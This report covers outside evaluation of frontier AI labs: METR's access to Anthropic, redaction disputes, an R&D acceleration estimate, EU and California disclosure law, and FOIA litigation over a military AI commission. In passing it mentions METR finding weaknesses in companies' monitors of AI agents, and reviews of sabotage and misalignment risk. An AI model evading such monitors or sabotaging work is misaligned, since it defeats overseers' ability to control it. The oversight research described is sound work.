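In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and examine unpublished evidence, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's summary. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve which of its unpublished evidence would be made public. Companies could also withdraw silently.

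These generous terms may help explain why four competitors agreed to take part, but they also make the public result harder to interpret. A company that approves evidence item by item could approve only the flattering items, or it could withdraw without an announcement if the findings were bad. Nothing suggests that any of the four did either.

METR continued its separate work with Anthropic. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It had access to five passages missing from the public version and to Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR staff have also tested the systems AI companies use to monitor their own AI agents and found weaknesses.

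The next review was much more critical. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its employees used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it.

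METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR published this original review together with a second one that accounted for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. This was useful because readers could see what the company had been prepared to argue before anyone outside checked it. The 2025 review assessed only the final version of Anthropic's report, though it described some of the earlier changes.

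### Employee-like access

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, was commercially sensitive. The evaluators would see this unpublished material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

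The fullest account of the terms is *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, by the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026). The six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged communications and information about the design of its models. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, but it may not reveal what they contain.

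Six people are far fewer than the ten thousand outside researchers Kokotajlo would admit, but they can learn things that testing from outside would not reveal. They can ask the person who ran an experiment why she dropped it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter as well as access. Repeating a test is difficult when the model and the data are both secret.

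The access also requires METR to keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. The need-to-know rule applies here too, and it limits how far METR's staff can check one another's work. There is some reason for these precautions. METR's *Updates* lists a 2026 theft of a key that METR used to reach public models, and later probing of its public systems by the attackers. METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

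### The assessment of November 2026

METR published its most ambitious study of Anthropic on 5 November. METR examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research and development, and by how much. If each model helps to build the next, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than anyone has prepared for.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units of text by which AI companies meter and charge for their models), which it used mostly to analyse data.

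*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that METR got more access than it expected, even though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR saw scores for unreleased models, though it neither asked for nor received a chance to try them. It also learned when models became available to most employees, so it could place a model that never went on sale on the same timeline as the public ones.

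Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main measurement behind this used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast that number rose before and after October 2025:

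acceleration = (points gained per year after October 2025) / (points gained per year before it)

METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

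Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic also had a rather slow period before late 2025, which could make its later progress look faster. However, the scores of newer, unreleased models made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump.

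METR then looked for the cause, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported METR's tentative estimate that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase by October. Other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. One employee thought hiring was the biggest of them. Another said colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas because AI did the setup.

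In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these estimates very little weight, with good reason. A researcher who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait for computing time to run them, and all ten may fail.

The estimate of 2 is therefore uncertain, but still useful. Before November, an outsider could plot the scores of Anthropic's public models and guess at the rest. The study added the unreleased models, the staff numbers and the view of people who had asked employees directly. Its weakest part is the inference from graded tasks to research as a whole, where much of the work is deciding what to try.

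### The evidence that METR could not publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with the fact that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it, and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material was confidential and might help its competitors speed up.

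METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether a finding depended on that material. It could also freely state its broadest conclusions about risk. A table in the assessment lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

This is a large change from 2025, when METR had found the redactions minor. The subject probably explains much of it. Kokotajlo's point that the arguments in a safety case rarely help competitors fits a report on sabotage quite well but a study of acceleration badly, because the facts that show why a company is speeding up would also help another company to do so. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, made the same argument on X. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own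 and conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. Brinsa points out that METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it and observed that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The redactions did more damage than their number suggests. METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Other experts would have been most useful in interpreting this ambiguous evidence, whereas readers would have lost little by taking METR's word for evidence that pointed clearly one way.

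Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had explained the problem in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argued that nobody yet has settled methods for judging whether a company might lose control of its AI, so an evaluator's verdict is not worth much without the evidence behind it. In Cotra's view, outsiders should have to trust evaluators' honesty but not their judgement on hard scientific questions. Published evidence would also let companies learn from each other's safety methods and let scientists notice if an evaluator was incompetent or too friendly to the company. Cotra thought METR's August report on the Hugging Face break-in had come fairly close to this standard. The November assessment fell well short of it because of a decision by Anthropic, not METR.

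News reports left out more detail. AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that it applied only to well-specified tasks.

Some of this secrecy may not need to last. In its assessment, METR referred to one unreleased model as "Model 3 Early". Four days later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, and METR (2026) identified the two as the same in its summary of tests on that model. Anthropic could set end dates for other redactions and lift them once competitors had caught up. It could also let a second evaluator read the redacted evidence and publish an independent interpretation. It already works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

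### Why Anthropic could redact so much

The power to redact any non-public information seems incompatible with the narrow categories that Anthropic had announced three weeks before. The study most likely ran under an older agreement, since METR began it on 12 August, two months before the announcement. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained that METR had also taken on that work before the announcement, without the new level of access, and that they expected different terms in future. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but it asked for no redactions, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

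Several sets of terms were thus in use during the same autumn.

| Project | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Full report, internal critique, written answers, one interview | Review it before publication |
| Misalignment review, 20 October 2026 | Internal version of the risk report | Veto it or redact any part |
| Acceleration assessment, 5 November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact any non-public information |
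| Tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November 2026 | The model and some information from Anthropic | Review and edit it, with METR approving the final text |
| Embedded team, announced 15 October 2026 | Internal tools, offices and staff | Redact within set categories, with no veto |

It is hard to tell whether the new terms would have allowed the release of the November evidence. Customer data and legal advice have little to do with how fast a company's research is going. The model design category is more relevant, and a broad reading of it could cover a good deal. Anthropic also described computing and training information as commercially sensitive in its announcement. A future study of acceleration will be a good test of how narrow the categories are.

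### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

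METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. That is 1.5 percent below 2, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

Anthropic's public sentence was not false, because the company's best guess was below 2 and it had reason to suspect that even this was too high. But a reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic was some distance from the line, when according to the private version it might already have crossed it. The difference matters because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of risk. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe,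 but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold.

The comparison therefore showed the public how close the company's own estimate was and that the company had doubts it had not published, neither of which could be learned from the August report. Anthropic deserves some credit for this, since it had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review and evidently left the point in. The public still had to wait until November to learn what METR had been able to read in the summer or early autumn, and by then Anthropic's work was several months further along.

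METR's later estimate of about 2 is for October and includes increases in the pace of improvement from all causes, so it does not settle who was right in August. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate from 1 to about 1.8, which is still below 2. The fault in the August statement was that it gave a false impression of precision, and only someone who had read both versions could have pointed this out.

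### How independent METR is

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the whole arrangement is close to worthless. Gyges (2026) answered *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no, a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms.

Gyges mainly objects to METR's social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic by that standard.

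METR says on its website that its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. This is weaker than the accountants' rule, because an evaluator with a friend at the company may still write the report if the friendship is disclosed. METR might find the stricter rule hard to follow, since many people who understand frontier models well have worked or socialised with company staff, but it could still apply the rule to the six people inside Anthropic. Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts publicly, which seems cheap and sensible.

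The financial ties are less direct. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Gyges traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI nonprofits. Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient paid for the centre from which METR split off, and for a RAND programme that recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that this money was always meant for METR but admits there is no proof. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably afford to buy at least some of its tokens, which would remove one objection. Anthropic's announcement said that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate.

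Gyges also points out that METR has about 35 employees, not all of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. How much this matters depends on the job. Two and a half people were enough to produce a rough answer to one well-chosen question in eleven weeks, but six people cannot watch everything a company of that size does. Fulfilling Amodei's promise that evaluators would verify Anthropic's safety practices and report incidents comes close to requiring that.

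The objection that Gyges ranks last looks like the most serious. Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave. Doing so would hurt Anthropic, because METR could say publicly what had happened. But an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to use milder language, and readers would find this restraint very hard to detect.

METR's record is only partly reassuring. In May it said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November that the company might have passed its own warning threshold. An evaluator under Anthropic's control would probably have done neither. Yet in both cases, and in 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. The risk may have been low, or METR may have been reluctant to reach the most damaging conclusion. A reader who cannot see the evidence has no good way to tell which.

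Anthropic has compared the scheme to banking, where regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. Like those examiners, METR's staff learn things by sitting near the people they examine, and they risk becoming too sympathetic to them. But unlike METR's staff, bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot remove them. METR does have the advantage of being able to publish its findings, whereas US rules generally keep examiners' findings about a bank confidential.

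Gyges accuses Amodei of making the comparison in bad faith, and METR of complicity for not correcting it, but offers little evidence about anyone's motives. METR had said of its earlier work that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. Gyges points out that Anthropic could have signed a contract giving an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. Lawmakers in Europe and California have begun to require outside evaluation by law.

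## Disclosure and outside evaluation required by law in Europe and California

When a company voluntarily admits outside evaluators, it chooses them, sets their terms and can ask them to leave, as Anthropic can with METR. A legal duty removes some of those choices. The company must disclose certain things, an authority can fine it for refusing, and its competitors must make similar disclosures.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets approved researchers obtain internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) makes AI developers publish safety documents and protects some employees who report dangers, but it does not require outside testing of their models.

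### Outside evaluators under the European code

The EU's AI Act places special duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns those duties into detailed commitments. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these commitments.

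The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code as a tool to help companies comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties the Code covers apply from 2 August 2025, and the Commission can demand information, inspect models and order recalls from 2 August 2026. A law amending the Act took effect a week before that second date and revised some of the Act's other obligations and deadlines, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026).

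Before release, a signatory must test its model for systemic risks and have qualified independent evaluators do so too. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists two exemptions. A company may skip outside evaluation if its model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it made reasonable efforts to find an evaluator and failed. If the search fails, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

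The exemption for comparably safe models could become very wide because developers make the comparison themselves. A developer that updates its models every few weeks could plausibly argue that most updates are no riskier than earlier models, but it would have to justify that claim to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for enforcing these rules.

Evaluators must have relevant expertise, keep the work secure and agree to protect confidential information. They get "adequate" access, which can include much more than an ordinary customer gets, such as the model's chains of thought and its activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. It can also include the version with the fewest safety restrictions, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be capable of carrying it out. However, the company still picks the evaluator, and people can disagree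 about what counts as "adequate".

Academics may find the rules that apply after release more useful. Signatories must then give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, under published selection criteria. They may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow the company's disclosure policy. That policy normally may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. Anthropic's older agreements with METR, by contrast, let the company veto some reports.

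The company must describe its risk assessment in a Model Report and give the AI Office the full text by the time the model goes on sale. It publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary must describe the results and safety measures in general terms, but the company may remove anything that would weaken those measures or reveal sensitive commercial information. The company must attach any available reports by outside evaluators to the full report, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their own findings.

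Most outside experts therefore depend on the AI Office to read the full report for them. The drafters doubted that the office had enough staff for this. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, with much higher pay for technical specialists. They pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had recruited from the leading companies despite having no regulation to enforce.

### How a researcher requests platform data

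Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines that at least 10 percent of the EU's population, about 45 million people, use every month. A researcher who meets the conditions becomes a "vetted researcher" for one project and can obtain data that the company has never published. National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators do the vetting. The final decision belongs to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which for most large platforms is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out most of the procedure:

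1. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in her own country or to the one where the platform is based. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) stresses that the application must demonstrate that she meets every condition. She needs a post at a research organisation, independence from commercial interests and a secure way of handling the data. She must also disclose her funding, explain why she needs the data and promise to publish her results free of charge.
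2. The regulator has 80 working days to approve the application or explain its refusal. It can extend this if it gives reasons, and it may consult independent experts.
3. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which sets a date and a method for giving access. It also publishes an overview of the request.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a copy of the DSA's text, gives the only two permitted grounds: the platform does not have the data, or access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, "in particular trade secrets". The platform must propose an alternative.
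5. The regulator decides within another 15 days. When a platform claims a vulnerability, the regulator considers whether the platform has substantiated it, how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the conditions of access already prevent it.
6. A platform that still disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator may decline to take part, and mediation cannot force it to change its decision.

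A platform could extend the process to about 230 days before anyone went to court if it used every step and the regulator agreed to mediate. That is about as long as an American expert waits for a Top Secret clearance.

The data can be very revealing. The regulation's examples include the data behind personalised recommendations, logs of changes to content moderation systems, and the results of pre-launch tests of new features. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data so that researchers have some idea of what to ask for, but researchers can also request data that isn't listed.

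### What has happened to the requests

The portal opened on 28 October 2025. One team applied that day for TikTok data and received a rejection on 19 February 2026, at about the 80-day limit. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) reports that the application failed on five of seven criteria, including proof of independence and data security. Two of the team had taken part in a pilot that discussed the new procedure in depth, so inexperience explains little of the failure. The regulation suggests that a simple declaration can be enough to show independence from commercial interests, but the regulator found that the team had not elaborated enough on its independence.

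Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and some covered AI features. A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026).

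Four months later the position was apparently the same. Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said in a talk on 16 September that regulators had approved none of the applications for non-public data, according to a summary in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). She said they were reading applications very closely and asking researchers several rounds of questions before considering approval. A project comparing several platforms needs a separate application for each. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote earlier that month, in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. AlgorithmWatch itself described only requesting access, in the first week of the scheme. Weller's account fits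 the official statements better.

The system will soon cover OpenAI, one of the main AI companies. On 31 August the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, as The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reported, and OpenAI's new obligations begin in January 2027. The classification rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect researchers to be able to investigate how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. It is less clear whether researchers can study conversations that involve no web search. However, OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as one.

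Article 40 would be much less useful for studying whether an unreleased model could help build a weapon. A request has to concern systemic risks in the EU from the designated service, and a model that OpenAI used only for its own research would probably fall outside that scope.

### California's disclosure rules

Unlike the European rules, California's SB 53 directly addresses models that a company does not release. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

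These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they identify and manage catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that these include risks from internal use. Developers must follow the framework and review it every year. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the report must also disclose whether third-party evaluators took part, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

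Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send summaries of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days of discovery, or tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Goodwin (2025) points out that the report must include whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can report incidents too. The office may pass reports to legislators and other agencies, but must first consider trade secrets and security. From 2027 it must publish an annual summary of incidents without naming the companies.

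The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (SB 53) allows a developer to redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the justification for it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Under SB 53 the developer describes its own redactions, whereas METR can tell readers about Anthropic's.

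SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption would probably cover a sentence like Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2".

Employees can often tell when a published document leaves out something important. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The employee must have reasonable grounds and may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

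SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. METR's staff inside Anthropic are not Anthropic employees, so they would not qualify either. The protection also does not cover anyone who takes the evidence to a professor or a journalist.

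### Challenging a redaction

Suppose an academic suspects that a company has removed too much from a published report. Under the European code she can write to the AI Office, which has the full text and can check whether the published summary is fair, but the Office doesn't have to act on her letter. The AI Act gives companies that build products on general-purpose models a formal right to complain about those models, but it doesn't give researchers an equivalent right. She could also try to interest the scientific panel, a body of independent experts created by the Act. The panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model and ask the Office to demand information from the company.

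She could also ask the Commission for its copy of the report under the EU's general law on access to documents, and challenge a refusal before the European Ombudsman or the EU's General Court. Her chances would be poor, because that law, like the US Freedom of Information Act, has exemptions, including one that lets the Commission refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in it. The AI Act separately requires the Commission to protect trade secrets.

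California law offers an outside expert less than European law does. Only the attorney general can sue to enforce SB 53's disclosure rules, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The expert can complain to his office, using the company's description of a redaction to explain what seems wrong, and he can then seek the unredacted original. But he doesn't have to act, and the law exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from public records requests.

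Article 40 works best because the regulator decides whether to accept a platform's objection to a request, and must do so by a deadline. The regulator has to tell the researcher about the objection and can ask for her views. If it narrows the request, it must update the public overview so other researchers can see what changed.

The platform still has more ways to contest a decision than the researcher. Only the platform can ask for mediation, although the regulator may invite the researcher to join. Matheson, an Irish law firm, notes that a platform which thinks a researcher is entitled to no data may be able to appeal under Ireland's broadcasting law. A researcher whose application fails is told why, but the regulation gives her no right to appeal. She would presumably have to ask an Irish court to review the decision, and few university departments could afford that.

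It is also unclear whether she could sue the platform directly. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, wrote in February that the case law had not settled whether individuals can enforce the Act in court, and he left that passage unchanged when he updated the post in October. Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, has had some success in Germany with the separate right to data that is already public. It sued X for refusing access before the 2025 federal election, and the court ruled that X should have granted it, according to TooLongDidntRead's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*. X then refused access for a study of Hungary's election. A Berlin court held that the group should have sued in Ireland, and the group had to win an appeal for the case to continue. An election can be over before an appeal is decided, so even a researcher who wins may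 get the data too late.

### The objection about leaks

Companies argue that any outsider who sees confidential material could pass it to a competitor, deliberately or carelessly. According to Weller, while the DSA rules were being drafted, platforms claimed that researchers would be negligent with sensitive data. She pointed out that the same platforms regularly sell such data. Her point weakens the objection for user data, but not for training methods, which companies do not normally sell.

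The Commission answers in the regulation's introductory text that commercial considerations are a reason to change how a researcher gets access, but not to refuse it automatically. A regulator can require a secure processing environment, where the researcher analyses the data without taking a copy away. Each user has an individual login, and the operator records who did what. The regulator can also require a confidentiality agreement, but the platform may not add its own restrictions that hamper the research.

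This protects well against the theft of files but less well against disclosure through published conclusions. Article 40 requires researchers to publish their results, and a result can itself be a trade secret. This is rarely a problem for a study of how a recommendation system affects teenagers, because a competitor gains little from the findings. But a finding about which training method made a model improve twice as fast would be valuable to every other developer, however securely the researcher had stored the data. There is no evidence yet on how often vetted researchers leak trade secrets, because none appears to have received any.

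The Code and SB 53 handle the risk by giving regulators more information than the public. This protects companies better, but it depends on regulators being able to judge the evidence, and most outside experts see only the summary.

### Where the rights stop

The AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. EU governments insisted on this exclusion because the EU treaties make national security their own responsibility.

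The word "exclusively" matters because many military systems now start as commercial models. A company that sells a model to the public in Europe must still comply with the Act for that model, even if an army also buys it. But the Act does not cover systems built from that model only for the army's use. If such a system had most of its refusals trained out, the civilian Model Report would reveal little about it.

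National security laws can also limit what the AI Office learns about civilian models. Signatories must send it their Model Reports unredacted, unless national security laws that apply to them require otherwise. An American company that knew the result of a classified US test of its model might therefore have to leave that result out.

California's SB 53 has similar limits. It allows redactions for national security, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Its whistleblower rules cannot authorise an employee to give classified information to the state attorney general, because federal law controls who may receive it. An engineer worried about a classified use of her company's model would have to take her concerns to a federal official cleared to hear them.

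## Public comment and open meetings on military AI

The European and Californian disclosure rules largely do not cover national security. The U.S. Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 does apply to panels of outsiders who advise the executive branch, including the military, and it lets the public watch their meetings and send them written comments. Two panels advised on military AI under the Act between 2018 and 2021, though one complied only after losing in court.

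### What the Act requires

Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a committee must announce each meeting in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and let the public attend. It must keep detailed minutes and make its papers available for inspection without waiting for a request. Anyone may file a written statement. The Act also requires a committee's members to represent a fair balance of views, but some courts have declined to enforce this because the Act gives no way of measuring balance.

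An agency can close all or part of a meeting if it will deal with classified matters or trade secrets. An official must put the decision and the reason for it in writing. The agency can also withhold papers that fall under a FOIA exemption. Federal regulations let members gather information and draft papers in private before an open meeting, so the public may see only the last stage of the work.

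The Act's main weakness is that it does not require anyone to respond to public comments. A civilian agency making a binding regulation normally has to publish a draft and respond to significant objections, and a court can strike the regulation down if it does not. But that procedure exempts military functions, and advisory committees do not make regulations. The Act does require the president to respond to public reports from committees that advise him. He has a year to tell Congress what he will do about their recommendations, or why he will do nothing, but people who wrote to the committees have no right to a response.

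### The commission that met in private

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in August 2018 to recommend how the United States should develop AI for its defence. Senior members of six congressional committees chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the rest. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Other members came from Microsoft, Oracle, and the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google. These people were outside the government and knew the subject well, but several worked for companies that stood to gain if the military bought more AI.

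The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group that campaigns for privacy and civil liberties, asked the Department of Defense for the records of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in February 2019, and asked the commission itself in September. It also asked to attend the commission's meetings. EPIC sued 16 days after the September request. According to EPIC, the commission held dozens of full and working group meetings in its first year and received more than 100 briefings, all closed to the public.

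### Why both laws applied

In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Judge Trevor McFadden of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled first on the records, holding that the commission was subject to FOIA. FOIA applies only to an "agency", which includes any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had used those same words when it created the commission. The government argued that a purely advisory body is not an agency, citing cases about the president's staff. McFadden answered that those cases were meant to protect the president's daily work from intrusion, and that the commission was not in the White House. The government itself had stressed that the president had no control over the commission.

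He also noted that in the same defence law, Congress had created another panel, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, and expressly exempted it from FOIA. Congress evidently knew how to write an exemption but had not written one for the AI commission.

After this defeat, the government argued that if the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee and so did not have to hold open meetings. Several older decisions said that a body could not be both. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), McFadden answered that federal law has two definitions of an agency. The general one requires substantial independent authority, such as the power to make binding decisions or compel testimony, and the commission had neither power. It was an agency only under FOIA's wider definition, and he found nothing to stop such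 a body from also being an advisory committee.

The government also argued that the Act excludes committees made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. McFadden pointed out that the commissioners had day jobs and had joined a body that Congress called temporary. If short government appointments were enough to exempt a committee, any agency could avoid the Act by briefly hiring its advisers.

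EPIC's victory is of limited use to other groups. The Act gives nobody a right to sue, so EPIC had to seek mandamus, a court order that makes an official perform a clear legal duty and is available only when no other remedy is adequate. Congress can also remove the duty in one sentence of a statute, as it did for the Solarium Commission and later for an advisory board to the agency that runs US spy satellites. The Act does not apply where there is no committee, so Protect Democracy had to rely on FOIA alone in its 2026 suit over the AI review rules.

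### What came out

The commission began releasing records in January 2020, and in March the court ordered it to process 800 pages a month. By its own count, NSCAI released more than 2,500 pages in response to more than two dozen requests.

Outsiders learned a fair amount about the commission's interests from the papers. They included a report on Chinese surveillance that described its consequences as "draconian" but also called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI. The report was unsigned, so it is weak evidence of what the commissioners thought. EPIC found only one reference to privacy risks in the first batch of working group papers. A briefing on best practice for advisory commissions contained no recommendations on transparency or public participation. Later batches included commissioners' emails and showed that Schmidt's ethics disclosure form ran to 38 pages, about three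 times the usual length.

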